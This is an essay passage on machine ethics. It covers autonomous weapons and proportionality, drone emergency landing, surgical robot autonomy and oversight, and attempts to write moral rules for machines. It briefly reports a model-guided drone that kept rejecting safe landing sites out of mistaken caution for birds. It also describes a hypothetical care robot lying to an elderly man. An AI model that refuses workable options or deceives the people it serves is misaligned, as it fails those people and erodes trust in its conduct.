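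In *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*, Zając (2023) accepts most of this but argues that autonomous weapons could still comply. He divides the proportionality test into three parts, which different people can do at different times: estimating the civilian harm, estimating the military advantage, and judging whether the harm is excessive. Software could do the first part, since predicting the effects of an explosion is mostly physics and military staffs already use programs for it. The software would need a list of sites such as power stations, because cutting off a city's electricity can kill people far from the explosion.

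The military advantage is harder to estimate, because it depends on the attacker's plan. A tank blocking the main route of an offensive matters more than the same tank elsewhere. Even people have no exact method for weighing the advantage against the harm. Zając asks how many lives it would be worth sacrificing to save Notre-Dame, and thinks one and ten are both defensible answers but a thousand is clearly too many. The law allows for this vagueness by forbidding only excessive harm, so close cases are not violations.

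Zając holds that no software short of human-level intelligence can judge whether civilian harm is excessive. That claim is less secure than it was in 2023, since language models can now discuss such cases at length, though their verdicts on Moral Machine dilemmas could change with the wording of the question. His proposal doesn't depend on the claim, because people would make the judgement in advance. A commander would set a limit on civilian harm for a particular target, and the weapon would cancel the attack if its estimate exceeded the limit. For common targets such as tanks, military staff would set a limit, or "price tag", for the whole class, valid for one sector of the front and revised every few days. In places without civilians, such as much of the sea and air, the weapon would not need a limit.

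Armies already work with preset limits. The 2025 study *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* takes its threshold for acceptable civilian harm from a US military concept it calls the "Non-combatant Casualty Value". Zając would change who, or what, compares the estimated harm with the limit.

Two legal scholars object to assigning each target a numerical value in advance. Marcus Wagner writes that nobody can know beforehand what destroying a radar installation at a particular moment will be worth, and Daniele Amoroso fears that a number for each target would trivialise the judgement. Zając replies to Wagner that commanders already judge the advantage ahead of time whenever they use a weapon that takes a while to arrive. He replies to Amoroso that people can agree on bounds without agreeing on exactly how many civilian deaths a target justifies; for example, killing a hundred civilians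 to destroy one tank is nearly always excessive, while killing one usually isn't.

The appeal to bounds does much to solve the problem of the missing unit. If reasonable people put the limit for a tank anywhere between one and ten deaths, a commander who sets it at one satisfies all of them. But commanders would set the limits, and by Zając's own account they tend to overrate the advantage of their plans and to value their own troops above enemy civilians.

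A limit on civilian deaths per attack also does not cap the total. If the limit is one death per tank, drones that destroy 200 tanks could kill 200 civilians without exceeding it. A commander can notice the total and stop the attacks, but the software will continue unless someone has also programmed an overall limit. Some of those deaths might bring no military advantage, since Zając expects that autonomous weapons would often fail to recognise abandoned vehicles.

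He adds in a footnote that Arkin's table has the same weakness as another author's smaller one, because more categories only move the vagueness from "excessive" to words like "medium". The taxi illustrates this. Unlike these words, a price tag is a number, so people can dispute it before anyone uses it.

### Would machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Arkin thinks autonomous weapons could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. In a chapter for UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office, he points out that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target's identity is uncertain. It feels no fear or anger, can combine information from more sources than a person could in the same time, and could report crimes by the soldiers alongside it.

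Arkin's best example is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He attributes the mistake partly to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into what they already believe. He says designers can build robots without this fault. They would still have to guard against a similar one, since Cruise's car in San Francisco also acted on a mistaken reading of events.

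Arkin acknowledges that moral and legal rules are hard to program because they are abstract, their terms change meaning with the context, and they conflict in particular cases. In 2017 he thought the technology was probably a decade or two away from the battlefield. In *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), a speaker at the Red Cross conference agreed that better compliance is technically possible if people invest in it.

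Sharkey doubts that it is close. A camera can detect a person, but no law defines "civilian" in terms a program could apply, and telling a fighter from a frightened farmer often requires understanding what people are trying to do. He also observes that a machine that lacks anger lacks pity too. A soldier may refuse an order to fire on a child, while a robot will follow whatever rules its owners load into it. Arkin's governor stores the law of war in memory that two people must unlock together, which protects against one rogue officer but not against a government that wants different rules.

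The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that a better record would not be enough. In his view, the law requires a human being to consider each decision to kill, and nobody may delegate that duty to a machine. His objection overlaps with the claim that machines cannot act for the right reasons, but it concerns what the law requires of people. Spoljaric (2026), president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, told the UN Security Council in November that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

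Arkin's case also relies on a comparison that favors the robot. Most of his examples concern soldiers in danger, but the pilot of a remotely operated drone is already safe and can use the same sensors. It would be fairer to compare the robot with that pilot, assisted by an ethical governor that can cancel an attack but never start one. The army would lose an opportunity if the governor wrongly cancelled an attack, but a person could still refuse one that it wrongly approved. This arrangement would keep much of the restraint Arkin hopes for, as long as pilots do not come to treat the software's approval as permission.

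Arkin gives reasons for making weapons more autonomous, such as that enemies may cut the radio link and that combat may be too fast for people to follow. These are reasons to expect autonomous weapons to be useful, but not to expect fewer civilian deaths.

### What governments have agreed

The UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. In 2023, its members asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons (CCW, 2025). The experts' draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

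According to 日本時事新聞 (2026), a Japanese news site, the version they adopted in September 2026 excludes weapons for which a person chooses the specific target and the time of the attack. It would cover Arkin's drone, because that drone finds its own targets, and also a drone that hunts tanks with price tags. It might not cover Zając's attacks on a target that a commander has picked.

At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, proposed negotiating a new protocol within a year. The United States wanted a non-binding document and five more years of work. It argued, much as Arkin does, that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

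Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Løvold works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but his account of the result matches that of ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Early on 21 November, the conference agreed that the experts would "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, but it did not commit to binding rules. A reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed from the text overnight.

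The experts must now write the instrument itself rather than only list its elements. They will also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, and they must decide by consensus. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and to limit the rest.

In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations, with the United States and Russia against. The Assembly decides by majority, so supporters could pursue a treaty there, but the treaty would not bind countries that didn't join.

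The conference did endorse the elements from September. Under these, armies should keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, area and duration of use, and be able to deactivate them where feasible, and responsibility stays with people. The elements restate the general law on civilian harm, so each army would still have to fill in a table like Arkin's for itself.

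### Where a failing drone comes down

The ethical governor can always do nothing, but a delivery drone with a failing battery will come down somewhere whatever its software does. Choosing where it lands is a milder version of choosing where a car swerves, and engineers use the same tools for both.

de la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments*, describe a system that needs only a downward-facing camera. A neural network labels each point in the image, and the software converts the labels into risk scores. Grass gets 0, other vegetation 1, and vehicles and pedestrians 4. The software then widens the dangerous areas to leave a margin around them and looks for the point *p* with the lowest cost:

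$$V(p) = \alpha\, R(p) + \beta\, L(p)$$

*R* is the risk score after widening, *L* is the distance from the point below the drone, and *α* and *β* are weights. Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.01 per metre. The weighted total is 1 for grass 100 metres away and 1.2 for shrubs 20 metres away, so the drone flies on to the grass, which has the lower total. If *β* is 0.02, the totals are 2 and 1.4, and the drone lands in the shrubs.

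With no shrubs and a *β* of 0.05, the grass would carry a penalty of 5 and a pedestrian directly below would carry a penalty of 4. Limits such as the system's safety thresholds, which vary with altitude, have to rule out landing on the pedestrian, because the weights alone do not.

The system also keeps the highest danger score it has recorded for each spot on the ground since the emergency began, so a road is still rated dangerous after the cars have passed. This caution is sensible, but it means that one false detection lasts until landing, and in a busy square the area rated safe can only shrink while the battery runs down.

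An emulated drone moving over recorded video of real cities landed successfully in more than 90 percent of tests. The people in the video could not react by running away from the falling drone or toward it. The drone's scores are also much cruder than a car's harm scores, because an empty parked car counts as much as a child. This makes no difference when the drone can reach grass, but it could determine who gets hurt when it can't.

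An aircraft that has farther to glide must consider a wider area. In *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, Tekaslan and Atkins (2026) simulated a light aeroplane with a failed engine near Washington, D.C. Their planner scores ground risk by the population density under the flight path and combines it with the risk of entering busy airspace. Its paths had a lower combined risk than those of a standard geometric method and disrupted air traffic less. When it counted only airspace risk, it took an average of 2.9 seconds to produce a path on a laptop. A lower combined risk does not guarantee a lower risk to people on the ground, because a path over sparsely populated land may pass through busy airspace.

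A population density map does not show a crowd that gathers for one morning. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (2026) describes an emergency landing system that gives a language model satellite images, information about nearby places and a description of the situation, such as a football match close by on a Thursday at 9 a.m. The model identified risks more accurately than the methods it was compared with. However, it runs on remote computers, and the resulting delay could matter if the drone is already falling.

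Such models also make mistakes that a fixed score would not. In *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025), a drone guided by a model that interprets images landed safely in 15 of 20 runs. It came down twice on a highway and twice on a cluttered roof. In the remaining run, it rejected safe sites until it ran out of attempts and had to land. It had refused to land on one clear rooftop to protect birds, because it mistook the pipes there for wildlife.

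## Surgical robots and harm to a single patient

A surgical robot injures its patient with every incision, but the patient has agreed to this and is also the one who benefits. (Living-donor transplants are an exception, since surgeons injure a healthy person to help a sick one.)

If the least-harm rule counted only immediate injury, a surgical robot would never operate. Cutting into someone with an inflamed appendix certainly injures them, while waiting another minute does almost no harm. The robot would therefore keep waiting, and the appendix might eventually burst. The Munich planner can choose a car's path by looking two seconds ahead, but a surgical planner would have to look weeks or years ahead and count the operation's benefits.

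Counterfactual harm compares an outcome with what would have happened otherwise. This solves part of the problem, because a successful operation leaves the patient better off than no operation would. But it doesn't determine how much pain now is worth accepting for more mobility later. A knee replacement causes weeks of pain and can make walking easier for years. Someone who hikes every weekend may badly want the operation, while someone with the same X-ray who seldom leaves the house may sensibly refuse it.

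### From level 0 to level 5

Researchers usually describe a surgical robot's independence on a scale from 0 to 5, which Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed for medical robots in 2017. Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, apply it roughly as follows:

| Level | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's hand movements and filters out tremor | da Vinci |
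| 1 | Guides or restricts the surgeon's movements | Acrobot, for cutting bone |
| 2 | Carries out a task the surgeon has chosen | ROBODOC, which mills the thigh bone for a hip implant |
| 3 | Produces a plan that the surgeon approves | CyberKnife, for radiation treatment |
| 4 | Performs a whole operation under supervision | None |
| 5 | Performs a whole operation without supervision | None |

Most robots in hospitals are near the bottom of this scale. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, reviewed 49 robots that the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, cleared between 2015 and 2023. Level 1, the lowest on their scale, includes remote-controlled robots like da Vinci. They put 42 robots at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. The level 3 robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. Only 19 of the 49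 had accompanying data from clinical tests.

Researchers disagree about which level of autonomy a given machine has. Ficuciello and colleagues put robotic bone milling at level 2 and Lee and colleagues put it at level 3, while Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put it at level 4, along with laser eye surgery. Gumbs and colleagues add that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators already work at level 5 "in all but name". Whatever its level, a bone-milling robot cuts a cavity according to a plan that a surgeon has approved.

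*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a technical standard for medical equipment that divides the work into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. A bone-milling robot may generate the plan and execute it, while the surgeon selects and monitors. Value judgements arise mainly in selection, which surgeons have kept for themselves.

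Companies are now trying to automate more of the execution. In 2025, Monogram Technologies reported the first fully autonomous knee replacement performed on a patient with a robotic saw, at a hospital in Ahmedabad, India. The operation was part of a trial that will cover 102 operations with three months of follow-up, according to MedTech Dive. Zimmer Biomet (2025), the implant maker that bought Monogram, says the FDA cleared a semi-autonomous version in March 2025. The company plans to launch the fully autonomous version in late 2027 or early 2028, MedTech Dive reports. In November 2026, Zimmer Biomet (2026) announced a new technology category called "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy", a name that implies the surgeon still leads.

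### Boundaries for the tool

The main way to make such robots safe is to limit where the tool can go. Engineers call these limits virtual fixtures or active constraints. Some guide the tool along a chosen path, and others keep it out of a forbidden region, such as the bone outside the planned cut. A simple boundary works like a spring:

$$F = \begin{cases} k\,d & \text{if } d > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

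Here *d* is how far the tool has gone past the boundary, *k* is the stiffness, and *F* is the force with which the robot pushes back. If *k* is 2 newtons per millimetre, a surgeon who goes 3 mm too far feels a force of 6 newtons, about the weight of a 600-gram book, and can still push on. A much stiffer spring makes the boundary almost impossible to cross. The stiffness resembles the penalty on a car's soft constraint, since it determines how hard the limit is to break. Other robots move only in response to the surgeon's push, and their software cancels any part of the push directed into the forbidden region.

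A boundary protects the patient only if it is in the right place. Bone keeps its shape, so a robot can rely on a scan from before the operation as long as the team has aligned the scan with the patient, but soft tissue moves with every breath. If a blood vessel shifts by 3 mm and the boundary doesn't, the robot will protect the wrong tissue. Researchers are developing software that finds and updates boundaries during the operation, sometimes by learning from expert surgeons, but learned boundaries can also be wrong. Ficuciello and colleagues therefore insist that surgeons must be able to override them, although an override can also let through a slip that the boundary would have stopped.

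Even when the boundary is placed perfectly, someone must still make the hardest choice, which is how close the robot may cut. If a tumour has grown to within 1 mm of the nerve that moves one side of the face, a robot that must keep its tool 2 mm from the nerve will protect it but leave some of the tumour behind. Whether to cut closer depends on how likely the tumour is to grow back, which is a medical question, and on how the patient weighs that risk against the risk of a paralysed face. The software can enforce a 2 mm or a 0.5 mm limit equally well, so somebody has to judge beforehand which to use, as with the minimum following distance for cars.

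### Robots that stitch and cut

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews together two cut ends of bowel, a difficult task because bowel is soft and slippery and a leak can be fatal. In the version Ficuciello and colleagues describe, people placed fluorescent markers in the bowel and a near-infrared camera tracked them. The software planned the stitches from the markers' positions and adjusted the plan as the tissue moved, while a force sensor limited the tension in the thread. On an anaesthetised pig, STAR outperformed expert surgeons on several measures of the finished join.

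In 2022, Axel Krieger's team at Johns Hopkins University operated on live pigs with an improved STAR, this time through small incisions. The software proposed stitching plans, a person chose one, and the robot carried it out. Its stitches were more consistent than those of surgeons working by hand or with a remote-controlled robot. But according to New Atlas' *Autonomous robot surgeon removes organs with 100% success rate*, staff had to mark the tissue, and the robot followed a blueprint.

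Krieger's group then built a robot that learns from examples. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two levels. The upper level gives instructions in ordinary language, either for the next task or to correct a mistake, and the lower level turns them into movements. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the system learned from captioned videos of surgeons operating on pig cadavers. It then had to perform 17 tasks, including finding, gripping, clipping and cutting certain ducts and arteries.

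SRT-H succeeded on all eight gallbladders in the test without human intervention, although it was slower than surgeons. With so few trials, even a robot that failed 30 percent of the time would have about a 6 percent chance of succeeding every time. New Atlas describes complete gallbladder removals, but Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) says the robot did "a portion" of the operation, which fits the paper's term, "step-level autonomy". The organs came from dead animals, so the robot never had to deal with bleeding.

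The next experiments were on live animals. In July 2026, Cockerill's *World First* reported that surgeons had used remotely operated humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from live pigs. A team in Seoul, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), went further toward autonomy in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They then trained software on the recordings and let it control two robot arms in tests on four other rabbits.

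The robot removed the appendix in three of the four rabbits, working for 15 to 34 seconds each time without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, one arm started in an awkward position and a limit on its joints stopped it before the software could act, so the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

The surgeon placed the instruments, could take over at any moment and pressed a key to tell the robot which phase of the operation it was in. The software also had a component for recognising the phase automatically, but its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6 percent of the time. The robot could switch on the electric current that cuts tissue only under fixed conditions. For example, the jaw of the cutting instrument had to be closed, and the software had to request the current twice in a row. The robot would also have aborted if an instrument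 had strayed more than 5 mm from its entry point in the abdomen, but the largest deviation under the software's control was 0.84 mm.

None of these robots weighed one harm to the patient against another. The closest example is a choice the researchers in the Seoul laboratory made between 31 versions of the software, before the robot touched an animal. They tested each version 16 times in a simulator and counted how often it strained an entry point too far. They couldn't simply choose the version with the fewest violations, because a robot that does nothing has none. They accepted more danger for more benefit, choosing a version that reached the appendix and closed its jaw on it in 13 runs, with three violations, over a more cautious one that did so in seven runs, with one violation.

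The simulations also showed that copying a good surgeon's movements more accurately doesn't necessarily make a robot safer. As the team let more of the neural network adapt to the surgeon's recordings, the predicted movements matched the surgeon's more closely, but the number of runs with violations rose from one to 11 out of 16.

### Bleeding during an operation

Suppose a future robot is removing a gallbladder through small incisions when blood fills the camera's view. Pressure slows the bleeding but hides its source. The surgical team can continue through the small incisions, convert to open surgery (which needs a much longer cut but gives a better view), or pack the wound, close it and operate again in a few days. If the robot simply stopped, the patient would keep bleeding. The figures below are invented. "Lasting injury" means damage to the bile duct that causes problems for years.

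| Option | Risk of death | Risk of lasting injury | Weeks of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.5% | 3% | 2 |
| Convert to open surgery | 0.4% | 1% | 6 |
| Close and return later | 0.6% | 1% | 5 |

No option is best in every column, so somebody has to weigh the columns against each other. One way is a cost function for a single patient:

$$L(a) = w_D\,p_D(a) + w_I\,p_I(a) + w_T\,t(a)$$

Here *p_D* and *p_I* are the probabilities of death and lasting injury after action *a*, *t* is the recovery time in weeks, and each *w* is a weight that reflects how bad that outcome would be for this patient. Suppose a retired man considers death as bad as 1,000 weeks of recovery and lasting injury as bad as 300. A self-employed builder agrees about death and injury, but each week off work is three times as bad for her because she earns nothing. A shopkeeper loses income in the same way, and he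 has also nursed his sister through a bile duct injury, so he counts it as 600. The totals are:

| Option | Retired man | Builder | Shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 16 | **20** | 29 |
| Convert to open surgery | **13** | 25 | 28 |
| Close and return later | 14 | 24 | **27** |

The medical facts are the same for all three patients, yet each has a different best option. The probabilities and recovery times are medical estimates, which surgeons can improve by collecting data. They can change which option is best, since continuing would be best for the retired man too if its risk of lasting injury were below 2 percent. They also depend on who is available to operate, because converting is more dangerous if the surgeon rarely performs open surgery. The weights depend on what the patient values, such as how much the builder minds six weeks without pay, which surgeons can't learn from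 surgical data.

An unconscious patient can't supply the weights, so doctors would have to ask beforehand. Few people could say that an injury is as bad as 300 weeks of recovery, but a doctor might ask whether they would accept four extra weeks of recovery to reduce the risk of lasting injury from 3 percent to 1 percent. Anyone who says yes considers the injury at least as bad as 200 weeks of recovery. Some values are better treated as hard constraints. Many Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, refuse blood transfusions even to save their lives, and a robot should not weigh that refusal against anything else.

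Delay also harms the patient. If each minute of bleeding adds 0.1 percentage points to the retired man's risk of death, each minute is as bad for him as an extra week of recovery. Three minutes of deliberation would then harm him as much as choosing his worst option instead of his best.

An incidental finding is different because treatment can often wait. Suppose the camera shows a suspicious lump on a woman's ovary during the same operation. Removing the ovary at once would spare her a second anaesthetic, but it could reduce her chance of having children, and she agreed only to have her gallbladder removed. If a few weeks' delay adds little risk, the surgeon should leave the lump alone and ask her when she wakes up. A cost function that counts only medical outcomes would leave out the benefit of letting her decide.

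If robots made moral decisions during surgery, consent would have to cover more than the operation itself. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest telling patients when a surgeon can override the robot and how its results compare with those of human surgeons. If the software also assigned weights to death, injury and recovery, patients would need to know who chose them.

### What a supervising surgeon can do

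Ficuciello and colleagues argue that the amount of oversight should depend on the robot's level of autonomy and on where and how it works. They borrow the term "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons. It means a person has the time and information to make a real judgement before the machine acts, rather than merely approving whatever it proposes.

A surgeon must watch a robot that stitches bowel more closely than one that mills bone, because bowel moves less predictably. Boundaries learned by software need more frequent checks than those the surgeon drew. When a robot proposes a plan, the surgeon needs to understand the reasons for it and have time to compare it with other plans. These distinctions are more useful than the levels alone, which are the same for bowel and bone.

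A surgeon supervising a robot can catch a bad plan or a slow drift, but may not react in time to stop a sudden wrong movement, so automatic limits have to prevent it. The rabbit experiment capped the instruments' speed at 50 mm per second. If a surgeon takes one second to notice a mistake and react, an instrument at that speed can travel 5 cm, which is a long way inside an abdomen.

Supervision also requires skill, which weakens one of the best arguments for automation. Few surgeons can sew together the tiniest blood vessels, and a robot that did it well could let less experienced surgeons offer the operation. But Ficuciello and colleagues point out that perhaps only experts could tell when such a robot was going wrong. They ask whether training could prepare other surgeons to supervise it, and warn that people may trust a machine over their own better judgement.

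Ficuciello and colleagues hold surgeons responsible for harm to a patient if they neglected their duty to supervise and could otherwise have prevented the harm. If the surgeons did everything the duty required, responsibility may pass to others, such as the manufacturer. That is fair only if a person can actually perform the duty. Lee and colleagues doubt that making the surgeon the final decision-maker will be enough for more autonomous robots. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) expects surgeons to become supervisors and coordinators, and warns that AI advice to the whole team could make it unclear who is in charge.

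Supporters of automation reply that surgeons injure patients too, and that a machine that never tires or trembles may injure fewer. Some evidence supports this. Ficuciello and colleagues cite a comparison of 78 hip replacements in which surgeons prepared some thigh bones by hand and ROBODOC milled the others, all from the same kind of computer plan. None of the bones ROBODOC milled fractured during surgery, and the implants in them fitted better on X-rays. Access to surgery also matters. *Evolving surgical teams* puts the worldwide shortage at about 143 million operations a year.

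The argument from consistency is strong for milling bone or spacing stitches, where everyone agrees on what a good result looks like. It is much weaker for the choice between continuing and converting, because a robot with one fixed set of weights would give the builder the same operation as the retired man. A software fault could also make a robot repeat the same error, injuring many patients before anyone noticed the pattern. For now, it is sensible to let robots perform the tasks they have proved better at and to leave the choice of task to a surgeon who has talked to the patient.

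Emergencies are the most plausible exception. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that a robot might one day treat severe bleeding from a burst aneurysm without waiting for approval, if it could stabilise the patient faster than a surgeon. They propose a new level between 3 and 4 for robots that act alone on a few narrow tasks of this kind. Similarly, implanted defibrillators already deliver a shock without anyone's approval when they detect a dangerous heart rhythm. Nearly every patient wants that shock, so a fixed rule serves them well. But some patients close to death ask their doctors to switch the device off, because they would rather die without being shocked.

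## Whether moral reasoning can be written as rules

One fixed rule can be enough for a defibrillator, but most moral decisions have too many exceptions for a single rule. Codifiability is the claim that a finite set of rules could capture correct moral judgement, including the exceptions, so that a machine could apply the rules without further judgement. Several research groups have written such rules for small sets of cases. Their programs work, and the cases they get wrong help show which parts of moral judgement are hard to write as rules.

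### Ranking duties

The philosopher W. D. Ross held that people have several basic duties, any of which can give way to a stronger one. He offered no formula for deciding which duty is stronger and relied on the convictions of thoughtful people. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that tries to extract a formula from ethicists' verdicts.

One set of examples concerns a car that can take control from its human driver. In one case there is a person ahead, the driver can't change lanes and hasn't begun to brake, and time is running out. Each option gets a score for how far it satisfies or violates each of five duties:

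| Duty | Take control | Leave it to the driver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Keep to the speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent imminent harm to people | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The ethicists say the car should take control. The program looks for the most general rule that fits this verdict and all the others. It starts with a rule that allows every option, then tightens the rule until it excludes all the options the ethicists rejected.

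One system learned a rule from six cases for choosing between two options. It prefers an option that does at least one point better than the other on staying in lane, preventing collisions or preventing harm. It also prefers an option that does better on keeping to the speed limit and at most one point worse on preventing harm, or one that is at most one point worse on every duty except preventing collisions. The rule can handle some exceptions. For example, the system stops an ordinary speeding driver but not one who is rushing a passenger to hospital.

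Five ethicists answered 28 questions about driving and three other subjects, and 88 percent of their answers matched the program's. That figure is inflated because 60 percent of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and because one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it 85 percent of the time.

The rule fails in a seventh driving case, where the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian and the program could take control and steer the car back. Taking control does better on staying in lane, while leaving the driver alone does better on preventing harm, so under the rule each option is preferable to the other. The program would have no reason to choose the one that spares the pedestrian.

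Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the rule, and adding this one would fix it. They use logical rules because they had earlier proved that fixed weights can't capture every relationship between duties. But fixed weights can do better than the rule here. A weight of 2 on staying in lane and on preventing harm, and 1 on everything else, reproduces all six verdicts and also lets the driver swerve. A much larger weight on staying in lane would fit the same six verdicts but make the car steer back toward the pedestrian, so six cases are too few to determine the right weights.

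The program takes the verdicts and the scores as given. Hooker and Kim object to both in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. They point out that irrelevant details can sway moral intuitions, and they doubt that ethicists' intuitions are any better than other people's. The review they cite for this doubt mostly compares ethicists' behaviour with their stated beliefs, which is weak evidence about their intuitions.

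They object to the scores using the example of a company that could please its shareholders by giving false evidence that sends a manager to prison. If 10,000 shareholders gain, they say, the program must score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to prevent this, but if only one gains, −2 is enough. This would be a serious flaw if the program used a weighted sum, but its rules set a minimum for each duty, so a rule could reject any option that does much worse on autonomy, however many people gain.

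### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The doctrine of double effect, an older rule, distinguishes between Thomson's trolley cases without relying on the number of lives at stake. It can permit someone to cause a death as a side effect of pursuing a good end, but not as a means to that end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, traditional Catholic versions absolutely prohibit killing innocent people as a means.

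Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned the doctrine into a test that a computer can run. An action passes if it meets these conditions:

1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a set amount, *γ*.
3. The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
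5. The agent would rather not have had to act at all.

The program leaves out the last condition, which requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would have preferred in other circumstances.

In their version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading for two people, and a switch would send it toward one other person instead. Each death counts as −1 and *γ* is 0.5. Throwing the switch isn't on the list of forbidden actions, it saves two people and kills one, and the agent intends only to save the two. To test whether the one death is a means, the program deletes every statement that mentions the person who would die and checks whether the two still survive. They do, because the trolley still turns, so the death is a side effect and the action is permitted. When the agent instead pushes someone in front of the trolley, deleting that person leaves nothing to stop it, so the push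 fails the test.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that this test for means is far from perfect. It gives a doubtful answer in Keeling's case of the motorcyclist skidding toward a crowd. If the car rams him, the collision is the means of saving the crowd. But when the program deletes him from the scenario, nobody is skidding toward the crowd, so the crowd survives and his death counts as a side effect under the test.

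Someone must also supply the program with the forbidden actions, the value of each outcome and the agent's intentions. The intentions are the hardest to supply for a car. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two cars that each hit a dog to avoid a person, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs. Only the other car passes, though both do the same thing. They argue that nobody can work out an agent's intentions from its values alone, since most people would value a million dollars without intending to win it. A planner that only minimises a numerical penalty may have nothing that corresponds to an intention.

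The test cannot handle uncertainty, such as a 10 percent chance of hitting a cyclist. It was also slow. Simulating the switch took 1.1 seconds, and checking whether the death was a means to an end took another half second, while the Munich planner makes a new plan every tenth of a second.

### One act, several principles

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes software that evaluates each act under several principles rather than one. The software starts from a diagram of what causes what, with a value for each outcome and a list of what the agent intends. The utilitarian principle permits only the act with the highest total value. The Pareto principle permits any act unless an alternative is better in some respect and worse in none.

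| Act | Utilitarian | Double effect | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw a switch, killing one person to save five | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Throw one man out of a sinking boat to save three | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Lie to an elderly man to make him exercise | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |

In the last case, a care robot tells the man that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. The doctrine of double effect forbids this lie because the man's false belief is the means of improving his health. Disagreement between principles can be useful because it gives the robot a reason to pause and ask a person, though a car with one second left to act has no time to do so.

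In the boat case, the doctrine surprisingly permits throwing a man overboard, which seems like an act it should forbid. Lindner and colleagues explain that he would have drowned anyway when the boat sank, so on their definition the act doesn't cause his death. The case of the drone that bombed a doomed refugee camp showed the same weakness in counterfactual definitions of harm.

A better definition of causation might not change the verdict, though. In the diagram, the others are saved because the man is no longer in the boat, and his death is a separate effect. If the diagram instead showed a single event, "the man goes overboard and drowns", his drowning would be the means of saving the others and the software would forbid the act. Whoever draws the diagram can therefore decide the verdict by choosing whether to show one event or two.

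Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel's *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019) applies such principles to whole plans, because a step that looks bad by itself may be necessary for a good result. One of its rules, based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, forbids a robot to cause harm or to allow harm it could prevent. In both the switch and the footbridge cases, this rule forbids every plan, including doing nothing. Writing the rule formally at least lets people discover this problem before a robot has to act on the rule.

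### Proving that a machine follows its ranking

Engineers can also prove that a program obeys the ethical rules they give it. Formal verification checks mathematically whether a program has a stated property in every situation its model covers, whereas ordinary testing covers only a sample. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, gave a software agent an ethical policy for ranking plans. They proved that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs", which means the least bad one when every plan is bad.

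The policy and the beliefs can both be wrong. If a verified agent had mispredicted the woman's path in Tempe, as Uber's software did, it could also have driven on, even though its proof was correct.

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) consider what such a proof should establish when people disagree about the right answer. They argue that collecting the values of everyone affected would not guarantee that the system is correct. A proof can therefore show that a program follows its policy, but someone still has to defend the policy.

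### The case against rules

Many philosophers think no set of moral rules could be complete. In a 1979 paper, John McDowell argued that however carefully someone turns their moral outlook into rules, cases will turn up where applying the rules mechanically seems wrong. He drew on Aristotle's view that general statements about how to behave "hold only for the most part". The swerving driver is a small example, because the rule worked in every case its writers had considered but failed in this one.

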